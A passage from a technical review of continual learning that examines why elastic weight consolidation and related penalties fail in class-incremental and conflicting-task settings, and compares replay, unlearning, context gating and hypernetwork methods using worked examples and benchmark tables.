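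Some of these errors are avoidable. Task B's points are available during its training, so a loss over all four outputs would penalise the wrong labels for (0, −2) and (−3, −2). But it would still not include the old points. Suppose training reaches the joint solution and then triples the weights of classes 2 and 3. The probabilities of the correct labels on task B's points rise from 0.61 and 0.66 to 0.95 and 0.997, so the loss falls, and the penalty stays at zero. But the old point (−1, 1) now scores higher for class 3 (1.5) than for its own class (1).

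The network may also lack the features it needs. If task A is to tell white cats from black cats and task B is to tell white dogs from black dogs, colour is enough for each task, and neither task trains the network to tell cats from dogs.

Lesort and colleagues tested the argument on three ten-class datasets in turn: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. When the network had a separate head for each dataset, EWC and two related methods clearly beat plain training. With a single head for all 30 classes, these methods were hardly better than plain training, while replay worked well in both cases. Lesort and colleagues tuned the penalty strengths on the multi-head version and reused them for the single head, so tuning them separately might have narrowed the gap somewhat.

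### What the old loss contains and the penalty loses

The argument assumes that the output layer grows as classes arrive. Van de Ven and colleagues instead gave the network all its outputs from the start, because the Bayesian derivation of the penalty requires it. The weights for later digits then exist during the first task, and that task's loss also depends on the scores for those digits. It rises whenever an image of a zero gets a high score for "nine". Kessler and colleagues point out that exact Bayesian updating over the five Split MNIST tasks should therefore recover the same posterior as training on all of them together.

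EWC loses this information when it replaces the old loss with a quadratic penalty. Suppose the network gives an old image's correct digit a probability of 0.999 and a digit from a later task 0.001. If later training raises the new digit's score on that image by 10, the network mislabels the image and its old loss rises from 0.001 to 3.1. But the curvature at the anchor is only about 0.001, so with λ = 1 the penalty for this change is ½ × 0.001 × 10², or 0.05. EWC treats the new digit's weights as unimportant because the network gave that digit such a low probability on the old image.

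Van de Ven and colleagues found little difference in practice between a full output layer and one that grows. However, a growing layer causes a problem when a task introduces a single class and that class has the only output. Its probability is then always 1, so all gradients are zero and EWC assigns no importance to any parameter.

Replay restores the missing comparisons during training. Another method trains a separate generative model for each class and makes the comparisons only at test time, by choosing the class whose model gives the image the highest likelihood. Van de Ven and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy this way on Split MNIST and 46.8% on Split CIFAR-100, without stored images or task labels, though with up to three times as many parameters.

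They also tested a version of Split MNIST in which the pairs of digits blend gradually into one another, so that neighbouring pairs appear together for a while, and the first pair returns at the end. Plain training reached 43.1%, a modified version of SI 42.7%, replay 93.9% and joint training 98.1%. They left out EWC because of the computation it requires.

### How much a better penalty can achieve

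Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, distinguish forgetting from what they call task confusion. A classifier can forget a distinction only if it once learned it, and a network that trains on Split MNIST two digits at a time never learns to tell a one from a two, because they appear in different tasks. The paper splits the classifier's loss into comparisons between pairs of classes. Of the 45 pairs of digits in Split MNIST, only five occur within a task, and the other 40 cross task boundaries.

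They prove that if the two losses have different minimisers, the best parameters for the within-task comparisons are not the best overall. A good overall result is still possible. In the four-point example, the joint solution also gets every within-task comparison right, but those comparisons alone don't determine it.

Khademi Nori and Kim go further and hypothesise that a network trained with a penalty can reach at most 100/T% accuracy after T tasks. A network scores this much if it classifies perfectly within each task but guesses the task at random, or if it gets only the last task right. Their results for EWC fit the hypothesis, with 19.9% on Split MNIST and 8.4% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, though they mention a few published exceptions.

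EWC-DR, which reverses the logits so that importances don't vanish when the network is confident, provides much clearer exceptions. Liu and Chang tested it on CIFAR-100, on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of smaller photographs. The final accuracies with equally large tasks were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | 100/T | EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
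| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 20% | 17.8% | 29.5% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 5% | 5.5% | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-Subset | 5 | 20% | 20.8% | 45.3% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-Subset | 10 | 10% | 10.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet-Subset | 20 | 5% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 20% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 10% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 21.5% |
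| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 5% | 5.3% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

EWC stays close to the proposed limit throughout, but EWC-DR exceeds it in all nine tests. The hypothesis therefore fits one weak version of the penalty, not penalties in general. The scores are also consistent with the result of Lesort and colleagues, who show that training cannot check the comparisons between old images and new classes. Many of these unchecked comparisons will still come out right if the features of old images survive and differ enough from those of new ones.

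Liu and Chang also ran tests in which the first task contained half the classes. On ImageNet-Subset with five further tasks, the final accuracy rose from 11.4% with EWC to 66.2% with EWC-DR. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 14.6% to 50.2%, but a network that perfectly retained the first 50 classes and learned nothing else would score 50%. EWC-DR averaged 63.8% over all stages of the CIFAR-100 test, compared with 58.6% for iCaRL, a replay method that kept 20 images per old class. Liu and Chang do not present EWC-DR as the state of the art, and other methods without stored images do better when there are many small tasks.

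### Does the failure come from a missing context signal?

In the Split MNIST experiments of March 2026, Cheng used 500 training images per digit, and replay stored a fifth of each old task's images. In one run with plain training, accuracy on each earlier pair of digits fell to 0% as soon as the network had learned the next pair. Random guessing among ten digits would have given 10%, so the network was consistently classifying the old images as newer digits.

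Cheng blames the lack of a context signal. The paper defines context channel capacity, C_ctx, as the largest amount of information, in bits, that a context signal can pass to the parameters used for prediction. For K equally likely tasks, Cheng claims that

average forgetting ≥ (1 − C_ctx / log₂ K) × maximal forgetting

where maximal forgetting is that of a network that remembers only the latest task. A method with no context signal has C_ctx = 0, so forgetting should be maximal under any learning algorithm. Replay already contradicted this above, and it is not the only exception among the methods that Cheng lists at zero capacity:

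| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 18.7% | 97.1 |
| EWC | 18.9% | 97.6 |
| SI | 16.4% | 97.1 |
| Imitating the old network's outputs | 24.2% | 54.8 |
| Replay | 85.9% | 12.5 |
| CFlow | 92.4% | 6.1 |

CFlow adjusts the parameters with a learned differential equation. It receives a context signal, but Cheng lists its capacity as zero because supplying the wrong context did not change its accuracy. CFlow also trained on the tasks repeatedly in random orders and replayed old data, so its score can't be fairly compared with EWC's. The score is still evidence against the theorem, which does not exclude such training.

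The proof goes wrong when it connects information about the task to accuracy. It runs in three steps:

1. If the parameters carry no information about the current task, nobody can reliably tell from them which task it is.
2. Whenever such a guess would be wrong, the network is using parameters suited to a different task.
3. Parameters suited to a different task give roughly chance accuracy.

But a single parameter setting that solves all five tasks also contains no information about which one is current. The network doesn't need that information from its parameters, since the image shows the digit. In a footnote, Cheng calls the chance-level accuracy an approximation that becomes exact when tasks share no class structure. That may be true of parameters trained on only one pair of digits, but joint training finds parameters that work for all ten.

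The first step also contains an error. With five tasks and no information, a random guess is right one time in five, so the error rate is 80%. Cheng's formula gives 100% because the proof drops a one-bit term as negligible for large K, although log₂ 5 is only 2.3 bits.

Step 3 would be reasonable if the tasks gave every input conflicting labels. Even then, a network with no context signal could avoid forgetting by freezing after the first task, although the conflict would still limit its average accuracy over all tasks.

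In a different argument, the "impossibility triangle", Cheng states that a learner cannot combine zero forgetting, training without old data and a fixed number of parameters. The proof assumes that the parameters can store at most C bits and that each independent task requires at least R bits. The contradiction arises only when the number of tasks exceeds C/R, and this limit would also apply to joint training.

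Replay reached 85.9% with the same network of about 235,000 parameters, so the network had room for a much better solution than EWC's. Cheng nevertheless attributes EWC's poor score to exhausted capacity. At Cheng's estimate of roughly 24 bits per parameter, the network could store 5.6 million bits, so five tasks would exceed the limit only if each pair of digits took up more than 1.1 million bits on average.

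### Joint training as a diagnostic

If a network trained on all the tasks together performs well, as on Split MNIST, the tasks do not require conflicting maps, provided that the network has the same outputs as the sequentially trained one and no context signal. The sequential network's failure must then come from the penalty or from never having been trained to compare classes from different tasks. The joint network has to be tested on held-out data, because a large network could memorise contradictory rules if each task's training set contained different images.

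A high joint-training score shows that the tasks' maps don't conflict, but a mediocre score doesn't show that they do. Joint training on Split CIFAR-100 reached only 49.8%, yet we know that its maps don't conflict because each image has a single label.

To separate the two remaining causes, one can restrict the network's choice after sequential training to the classes of the image's own task. If accuracy on old tasks recovers, the network has kept the old distinctions, and the errors come from comparing classes across tasks. If it does not recover, the penalty has failed to protect what the network had learned.

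In domain-incremental Split MNIST, all tasks share the same two outputs, so the old loss already includes every comparison the network has to make. EWC still fell far short of joint training, which suggests that the penalty approximates the old loss poorly.

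## Results on drifting data and changing facts

Whether a penalty succeeds on changing data depends on what the experimenter measures. Research on data streams usually tests a model only on the current mapping from inputs to outputs, while continual-learning research usually tests it on every task so far. Cossu and colleagues scored the same models both ways, and replay ranked best on one measure and worst on the other.

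Cossu and colleagues gave the MNIST digits five yes-or-no labellings in turn: whether the digit is even, above 4, a multiple of three, prime (counting 1), or from 2 to 5. If all digits are equally common, no fixed function can average more than 62% accuracy over these five tasks. They scored the models by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for chance agreement.

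Plain training scored 0.24 and replay 0.27, averaged over all labellings so far. But replay did much worse than plain training on the current labelling, because its stored images still had their old labels. When the question was always "odd or even?" and only the digits changed, replay averaged 0.94 and plain training 0.46.

Cossu and colleagues expect the same contradiction to arise with penalties, though they did not test EWC. AGEM, a related method, alters any update that would raise the loss on stored examples. It also scored 0.24 on the conflicting labellings, no better than plain training.

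### Temperature forecasts for changing buildings

In some applications, only the current mapping from inputs to outputs matters. In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) compared ways of updating a network that predicts a house's indoor temperature over the next hour from recent indoor and outdoor temperatures, sunshine and the heating signal. They took a network trained on 450 simulated houses and adapted it to 40 others, updating it every two months for seven simulated years.

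Each house had a 70% chance of an insulation retrofit and a 75% chance of at least one change of occupants. A retrofit is concept shift because the same weather and heating then lead to a different indoor temperature. A change of occupants is also concept shift for this network, since its inputs don't include how many people are at home or when they open the windows. Seasonal changes affect only the inputs, so they are not concept shift.

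Raisch and colleagues tested each updated network on the following two months:

| Method | Data for each update | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Memory Learning | New data and data from the same season a year earlier | 0.106 °C |
| Retraining since the last change | All data since the last retrofit or change of occupants | 0.109 °C |
| EWC | New data and 1,000 stored examples | 0.110 °C |
| No updates | First period only | 0.163 °C |

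EWC's error was about a third lower than that of the network without updates, and only 0.004 °C above the best method's. But the test did not include plain fine-tuning on the new data, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the penalty rather than from updating at all. The stored examples may also have helped.

A smaller test, on eight houses with monthly updates and no retrofits or changes of occupants, did include plain fine-tuning. EWC showed a small benefit under input shift, with an error 2% to 6% lower than plain fine-tuning's in every year. In the fifth year the errors were 0.080 °C for EWC, 0.084 °C for plain fine-tuning and 0.072 °C for Seasonal Memory Learning.

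Raisch and colleagues also cite a study of electricity demand in which EWC was one of the two best methods overall, but plain fine-tuning coped best with one type of drift. (They call that drift sudden in one passage and gradual in another.)

They do not consider forgetting a major concern for buildings, because only performance on new data matters. For example, once a house has better insulation, nobody needs forecasts for the house as it was before.

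### Why a mild pull towards old values can help

Even if the old map no longer matters, the old parameters can contain useful information about the new one. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the new data alone would give an unbiased estimate of its correct value with variance v. The old value is wrong by a mean squared distance d², which includes both its original error and any change in the map. With a quadratic loss, EWC ends at an average of the two values, with weights 1 for the new estimate and λ for the old value. If their errors are independent, the expected squared error is

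(v + λ²d²) / (1 + λ)²

This is smallest at λ = v/d². The less informative the new data and the smaller the change in the map, the stronger the penalty should be. For example:

| Situation | v | d² | Error without penalty | Error with λ = 0.25 | Error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little new data, small change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Little new data, large change | 1 | 100 | 1 | 4.64 | 0.99 |
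| More new data, small change | 0.1 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.098 |

A mild penalty lowers the error by a fifth in the first case but more than quadruples it after a large change. A learner would therefore have to weaken the penalty when it detects such a change.

The first case probably resembles most updates in the building study. One or two months of data cover only one season, while the old parameters also reflect the others. Most of a house's physics stays the same between updates. The penalty helps here because the old and new maps are similar, so its success does not show that EWC can retain two conflicting maps.

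### Removing outdated examples

A learner that stores old data can delete or correct outdated examples. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* applies this idea to replay. Its experiments bring back image classes from earlier tasks with their pixels permuted but their labels unchanged. The paper calls this concept drift, but in the terms used here it is input shift.

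Adaptive memory realignment (AMR) works in three steps:

1. For each returning class, compare how uncertain a fixed, pretrained network is about the stored images and about the new ones.
2. If the two distributions of uncertainty differ enough, delete all stored images of that class.
3. Fill the free places with newly labelled images of the class.

The paper tests AMR with five replay methods and no penalty method. With basic replay on CIFAR-10, the final accuracies were:

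| Stored images | No drift | Two drifts, no adaptation | Two drifts, AMR | Two drifts, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4% | 29.3% | 49.3% | 46.9% |
| 5,000 | 66.2% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Without adaptation, drift lowered the score by 30 points with the large memory and only 5 with the small one. The paper suggests that a larger memory keeps outdated images longer and so reinforces outdated features. AMR also supplies new labelled images, so deletion alone does not explain its gain. With the small memory, AMR scored higher than the run without drift.

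The labels on the deleted images were still correct, since an unpermuted photograph of a cat still shows a cat. One function could in principle recognise both permuted and unpermuted images. Deleting the old images makes sense if the old appearance will not return, but not if the model must recognise both.

The permutations are also far more severe than the natural drift in the paper's other test, which used photographs from 2004–2005 and 2012–2014. In that test, two drifts lowered the accuracy of basic replay only from 45.0% to 44.3%, and AMR raised it to 51.5%. The uncertainty test detected only about half of these gradual changes, so the experiment compared image features instead.

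When labels change, a replay method can keep its stored images and correct only their labels. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) simulates a user who starts to dislike images they used to like. Its method relabels groups of stored images when recent examples contradict their labels.

EWC with a single accumulated penalty has no comparable option. It cannot remove the contribution of one outdated class because it does not store each class's importances separately.

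### Removing outdated data from the parameters

The method in *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* unlearns the oldest chunk of data and then trains on the newest, instead of retraining from scratch on the latest L chunks. The unlearning step estimates how the parameters would change without the oldest chunk, using that chunk's gradient and an approximate inverse Hessian.

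In the one-parameter model with targets of 1 and −1, exact unlearning with a window of ten tasks would bring θ from 1 to 0 after five reversed tasks and to −1 after ten. Fully accumulated EWC needed 100 reversed tasks to reach 0.

In a neural network, unlearning is only approximate, and training on the newest chunk can also damage what the network learned from the chunks still in the window. If each step adds an error of at most δ to the parameters, they can be up to Lδ away from those of a retrained network after a full window. The resulting increase in loss is at most

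(β/2)(Lδ)²

where β limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the window therefore quadruples the bound. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, so it does not cover the ResNet-18 network in the experiments.

Those experiments include both types of shift. In the MNIST streams, images become noisy or noisy images become clean, while the labels stay the same. In the Fashion-MNIST streams, most types of clothing switch between the categories "fashionable" and "unfashionable", so the same image needs a new label. The number of chunks each method needed to recover was:

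| Change | What changes | Retraining on the window | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to noisy digits | Inputs | 17.0 | 6.3 |
| Noisy to clean digits | Inputs | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Clothing categories, first direction | Labels | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| Clothing categories, reverse direction | Labels | 13.3 | 47.0 |

Unlearning took about a third of the computing time per chunk. It recovered faster when only the inputs changed, but more slowly when the labels changed, making old knowledge false. The paper attributes the slower recovery to label changes affecting the higher-level structure of the classes.

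The experiments compare unlearning only with window retraining. The paper proposes adding EWC in future work, since the curvature estimate from the unlearning step could also provide the penalty's importance weights. The penalty would have to leave out the curvature of outdated chunks, or it would protect the knowledge that the unlearning step is meant to remove.

### Adding facts without contradicting old ones

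Knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), offer a simple test of factual updating. Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, applied EWC to FB15k-237, a graph with 14,505 entities, 237 relation types and 272,115 training triples. Their model learns a vector for each entity and relation, so that the first entity's vector in a triple plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's.

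They divided the triples into four tasks, either by relation or at random, and trained on them in sequence. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), scaled so that a correct answer ranked first counts 100, one ranked second 50, and one ranked third 33. Forgetting is the drop in each task's score since the model learned it, averaged over the tasks.

| Training | Forgetting, split by relation | Final MRR, split by relation | Forgetting, random split |
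|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 12.6 | 20.6 | 2.8 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 3.9 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 6.9 | 24.2 | 5.1 |

When each task had its own relations, EWC nearly halved forgetting. The stronger penalty led to the least forgetting, but the weaker one gave a better final score, probably because it interfered less with learning new triples. When the triples were split randomly across tasks, EWC increased forgetting. Each random task contains most of the relations, so later training can help with earlier triples, and the penalty may limit this benefit.

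No earlier triple becomes false in any of the four tasks, so these results concern added facts and do not measure how well a model replaces an old answer.

The same is true of the synthetic biographies in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), where language models first learn facts about one group of people and then about another. Wang, Shang and colleagues analyze a one-layer transformer and conclude that penalties change only how fast the parameters converge, whereas replay also changes the values they converge to. This conclusion depends on the assumptions of their simplified model. It cannot hold for quadratic penalties in general, because λ determined the final value of θ in the one-parameter example.

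### Replacing facts in language models

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing contradictory facts. They taught the language model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. Most conflict with general knowledge, such as the claim that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. This contradicts what the model had learned about metals, but the model had no earlier answer about Zorvathine to replace.

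After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if each fact's training data only repeated the same statement, and 46% if it contained 24 varied examples. In a separate experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect.

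They also tested O-LoRA, a penalty that pushes each new update towards directions that earlier updates did not use. Unlike EWC, it does not measure the importance of individual parameters. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference they do not regard as a clear improvement. The updates hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so the penalty had little to remove.

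The model sometimes answered questions about a fact incorrectly without having lost the fact entirely. After training on repeated statements, it got every test question about some facts wrong, yet for those facts it typically retained 69% of the increase in the original statement's log-probability.

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) studies updates that contradict facts a language model has already learned. It argues that EWC-style protection is hard to apply there because a language model doesn't learn facts as separate tasks, which makes it difficult to assign particular weights to particular facts. EWC also needs more memory and computing time than replay, as noted in *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark that includes EWC and updates language models with each month's web text.

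A direct test would train a model, with and without the penalty, to give a new answer to a question it already answers correctly. It would then score the new answer, the old answer and unrelated facts. There seem to be no published results from such a test for EWC, but a two-weight model shows what it could reveal.

Suppose the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned two facts. The input (1, 0) requires the output 1, and so does (1, 1). The old weights are (1, 0). The first fact then changes, so that (1, 0) requires −1, while the second remains true. With half the squared error as the loss, λ = 1 and the old facts' Fisher matrices added together, the results are:

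| Penalty during the update | Output for the changed fact (old: 1, new: −1) | Output for the unchanged fact (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Full Fisher matrix from both old facts | 0 | 1 |
| Full Fisher matrix from the unchanged fact only | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonal Fisher from the unchanged fact only | 0 | 0 |

Plain training learns the new answer but gets the unchanged fact wrong, because both use w₁. The full penalty computed from both facts preserves the unchanged one but leaves the other halfway between its old and new answers. Only the full penalty computed without the outdated fact gets both answers right. The diagonal penalty gets both wrong, even without the outdated fact, because it penalises the increase in w₂ needed to offset the fall in w₁.

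## Telling the network which map applies

A network that receives only x cannot fit conflicting maps. If it also receives a context signal c that identifies the task, it computes f(x, c) instead of f(x). One set of parameters can then represent both maps, and the lower bounds on the error fall to zero. For two equally common tasks, the signal has to carry one bit of information. Cheng's context channel capacity measures this kind of quantity.

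### One function for y = x and y = −x

In the earlier one-parameter example, task A required the output x and task B required −x. Let c be 1 in task A and −1 in task B, and let the model predict θcx. Then θ = 1 solves both tasks. After training on task A, EWC anchors θ at 1, where task B's loss, ½(θ − 1)², is already zero. Task B therefore requires no change to θ, and the penalty stays at zero.

This case is unusually easy because the formula θcx already contains the relation between the two tasks. A more general model has to learn what the signal does:

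prediction = (θ₁ + θ₂c)x, with c = 0 in task A and c = 1 in task B

Training on task A from zero raises θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ at 0, so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. Task B then needs θ₁ + θ₂ = −1. The results are:

| Penalty during task B | Final (θ₁, θ₂) | Task A's output for x = 1 (correct: 1) | Task B's output for x = 1 (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Uniform, λ = 1 | (0.33, −0.67) | 0.33 | −0.33 |
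| EWC, any positive λ | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

Plain training changes both weights and forgets task A, even though the model receives the task signal throughout. McCloskey and Cohen's network failed in the same way on word lists. EWC changes only θ₂. With the task signal, any positive λ solves both tasks, which no value could do without it.

The signal c also has to enter the network in a way that lets it change the slope. If the model predicts θ₁x + θ₂c, the signal can only shift the line up or down. When the inputs average zero, the best such model outputs zero for everything, as it did without a signal. In Störk's terms, the incompatibility is gone but the model lacks the capacity to use c. A network that multiplies c with x, or feeds both into a layer of nonlinear units, can reverse the slope.

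### EWC's agent for ten Atari games

In the second half of their 2017 paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave EWC a context signal and trained one network on ten Atari games. The network was a deep Q-network, which takes the last four screens as input and estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Each run drew its ten games from a pool of 19, each of which a separate network could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. The games came in random order and could return several times. All the games used the same 18 outputs, one for each possible action.

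Besides the penalty, the agent had three components that depended on the game:

- **Task recognition:** a statistical model inferred the current game from the screen.
- **Separate replay buffers:** the agent stored recent experience from each recognised game separately and trained on random samples of it.
- **Game-specific biases and gains:** unit i in each layer computed y_i = (Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i^c) g_i^c. All games shared the weights W, but each game c had its own biases b and gains g.

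A gain c, set to 1 in one task and −1 in another, would turn θx into θcx, so the network could in principle hold conflicting maps with only a few extra parameters.

The recognition model treated the game as the hidden state of a Markov process that usually stays put and occasionally switches. For each known game, it kept a probability distribution over the value of every pixel. It calculated each game's current probability from its previous probability, the chance of a switch, and how well its distribution predicted the current screen, then chose the most probable game. To keep the distributions specialised, it updated all of them during a short window, then undid every update except the one to the distribution that best explained that window. It also kept one untrained distribution, and if that one was selected, the agent registered a new game.

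At each switch between games, the agent computed the Fisher information and added a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, but only for games it had played for 20 million frames. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With plain gradient descent, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several games, though its total remained below that of ten separate networks.

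When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave the agent the true game label instead of the inferred one, the score improved only modestly, which suggests that recognizing the game was not the main obstacle. Both versions of the agent had a context signal, so the result does not show that context matters little. They also did not report the score without the game-specific gains or the separate buffers, so the agent's performance can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

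The games probably did not conflict in the strict sense either, since games such as *Breakout* look different from one another on the screen. The recognition model relied on these differences. It used only the pixels, so it could not have distinguished two games with identical screens and opposite rewards. He et al. add that the model needs exact likelihoods for the observations, which limits its use on more complex tasks.

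### Switching off part of the network

A context signal can also decide which units take part in a task. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, combined this idea with EWC and SI. For each task, they picked 80% of the hidden units at random and set those units' activity to zero whenever the network was trained or tested on that task.

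Each task uses 400 of the 2,000 units in each hidden layer, and any two tasks share about 80. A connection between two hidden layers matters only if the units at both ends are active, which is true of 4% of these connections in any one task. After 100 tasks, each connection has been active in about four tasks instead of all 100. Inactive connections receive no gradient and gain no importance, so importances build up much more slowly and many weights stay free to change. Masse and colleagues measured this with SI and found that gating reduced the average importance of connections between the hidden layers from 0.076 to 0.026. During the 100th task, these weights moved almost seven times as far as they did without gating.

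The method has to store which units are active in each task. At one bit per unit, this takes only 50 kilobytes for 100 tasks, in addition to the usual anchor and importances. The penalty still has to protect the weights that several tasks share.

Masse and colleagues tested this on two sequences of 100 tasks. One was Permuted MNIST. The other divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into groups of ten, and all groups shared the same ten output units. They compared gating with an ordinary context signal, a vector with one entry per task that fed into both hidden layers, and with a network split into five separate parts. The average final accuracies were:

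| Method | Permuted MNIST | ImageNet, shared outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| EWC | 70.8% | 11.6% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| EWC and context signal | 87.3% | 44.4% |
| EWC, context signal and five subnetworks | 91.4% | 42.5% |
| EWC and gating | 95.4% | 52.4% |

On ImageNet, EWC alone was barely better than guessing, and telling the network which task it was doing raised accuracy by 33 percentage points. EWC with gating came close to 56.5%, the accuracy of networks that learned each task from scratch and had to perform only that task. Gating alone reached 97.1% on the first ten permutations, but the overlaps between tasks accumulated over 100 permutations.

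The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) concludes that gating alone is not competitive with penalties such as SI but works very well combined with them. The claim about gating alone fits the results on Permuted MNIST but not those on ImageNet with shared outputs, where gating alone beat both EWC alone and SI alone by more than 15 points.

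Neither sequence contains conflicting maps, because no image appears with two different labels. Masse and colleagues did include conflicting maps in a third experiment, which trained a recurrent network on 20 tasks from neuroscience. The network saw moving dots and chose a direction in which to respond. For the same stimulus, the correct response was the direction of motion in the "Go" task and the opposite direction in "Anti-Go". With SI and an ordinary context signal, accuracy averaged 80.0% over the 20 tasks and was 43.1% on the worst. With SI and gating, it averaged 98.2% and was 92.9% on the worst. Both networks had all the information they needed, so the difference lies in how well they learned to use it when trained on the tasks in sequence.

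An ordinary context signal can also act as a gate, because a strong negative input from it can switch off a hidden unit entirely. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* found that a network trained on two tasks in alternation learned such connections by itself, so that each task used its own group of units. Training on one task after the other did not produce this division. When the experimenters set the connections by hand, the network learned the tasks in sequence without forgetting the first, even with no penalty.

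Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify the current task. They also doubt that it helps the network reuse old knowledge in a new task, because it picks the units at random.

### Generating the weights from a task embedding

A context signal can also generate all of a network's weights, rather than select part of the network. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the target network. In *Continual Learning with Hypernetworks*, von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019) give each task an embedding, a short vector e_t learned along with the task. The hypernetwork h, with parameters φ, turns this vector into the target network's weights, h(e_t; φ). The model θcx is a small example of a hypernetwork, where c is the embedding and θc is the generated weight.

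The target network no longer has to serve conflicting tasks with one set of weights, but the hypernetwork itself can still forget. Training on a new task changes φ, and with it the weights generated for old tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore penalise changes in those weights. For task T the loss is

L_T(φ) + β/(T − 1) × Σ_{t<T} ‖h(e_t; φ*) − h(e_t; φ + Δφ)‖²

φ* is a frozen copy of the hypernetwork's parameters from before task T, and β sets the penalty's strength. At each step, the program first computes Δφ, the change that the new task's loss alone would cause. It then evaluates the penalty as if it had already made that change, and uses the total loss to compute the actual update.

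EWC penalises changes to the parameters, whereas this penalty allows any change to φ that preserves the weights generated from the old embeddings. It needs no old images because it has to preserve only one hypernetwork output per task, the full set of target weights. It also does not account for the importance of each generated weight, so it penalises a change to one that hardly affects the old task as much as an equal change to a crucial one.

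The system stores one embedding per task and the frozen copy φ*. In the experiment with ten permutations of MNIST, each embedding had 24 numbers. The hypernetwork had about 2.03 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 2.13 million weights it generated, because it produced them in pieces and used the same parameters for each piece.

With the task label, the hypernetwork reached 99.8% on Split MNIST. To work without the label, von Oswald and colleagues ran each test image through the target network once for every stored embedding and kept the answer with the lowest entropy, or the most confident one. When all tasks shared two outputs, this gave 87.0% accuracy, still far above online EWC's 64.3%. Training a separate classifier to recognise the task, with generated images of old digits as replay, raised accuracy to 94.4%. On Permuted MNIST, choosing by entropy gave 92.8%, compared with 94.4%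 for online EWC and 97.6% for the hypernetwork with the true label. Errors in recognising the task lowered accuracy there by more than the separate weights raised it.

Choosing the most confident answer depends on the network giving uncertain predictions for images from other tasks. It fails when the maps conflict. If one embedding produces a network that confidently labels an image "zero", and another produces one that confidently labels it "nine", both predictions have low entropy and the image doesn't show which map applies.

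None of these image benchmarks has conflicting labels. An illustrative regression experiment in the paper also avoids conflict by using three polynomials on separate ranges of x. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that an ordinary network could learn all three jointly only because the ranges did not overlap.

*EWGN* (Sawant and Miyapuram, 2025) feeds the image itself to the hypernetwork and applies EWC to the hypernetwork's weights. The network learned MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second. Accuracy on digits hardly changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%, but accuracy on clothing reached only 73.9%, compared with 83.2% without the penalty. An ordinary network with EWC kept 95.4% on digits and reached 85.5% on clothing, so the hypernetwork showed less forgetting but more intransigence. Because the generated weights depend only on the image, they could not resolve conflicting labels for the same image.

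### Inferring the task from recent labels

When the input does not reveal which map applies, the network may be able to infer it from recent labelled examples. To do this, He and colleagues divide the learner into a "what" part, which infers a context c from the examples, and a "how" part, which turns c into a model for the current task. They use the previous batch and its labels as the examples, assuming that the task rarely changes between batches.

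The model θcx shows how this can work. Suppose θ = 1 and c starts at 0. Given the example x = 1, y = −1, the learner takes one gradient step on the loss ½(θcx − y)², changing c but not θ. With a step size of 1, this gives c = −1, and the model predicts −2 for x = 2. If the example were x = 1, y = 1 instead, the same step would give c = 1. The learner can therefore recover either map from one example while keeping the same θ.

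One of the systems that He and colleagues tested uses the same procedure with a mask as its context. The mask m has one entry for each weight of the network. For every new batch, training runs as follows:

1. Start from a fixed initial mask and take one or a few gradient steps on the previous batch, changing only m.
2. Multiply each shared weight by the matching mask value, squashed to lie between 0 and 1.
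3. Predict the new batch with the resulting weights.
4. Once the labels arrive, update the shared weights to reduce the error of that prediction.

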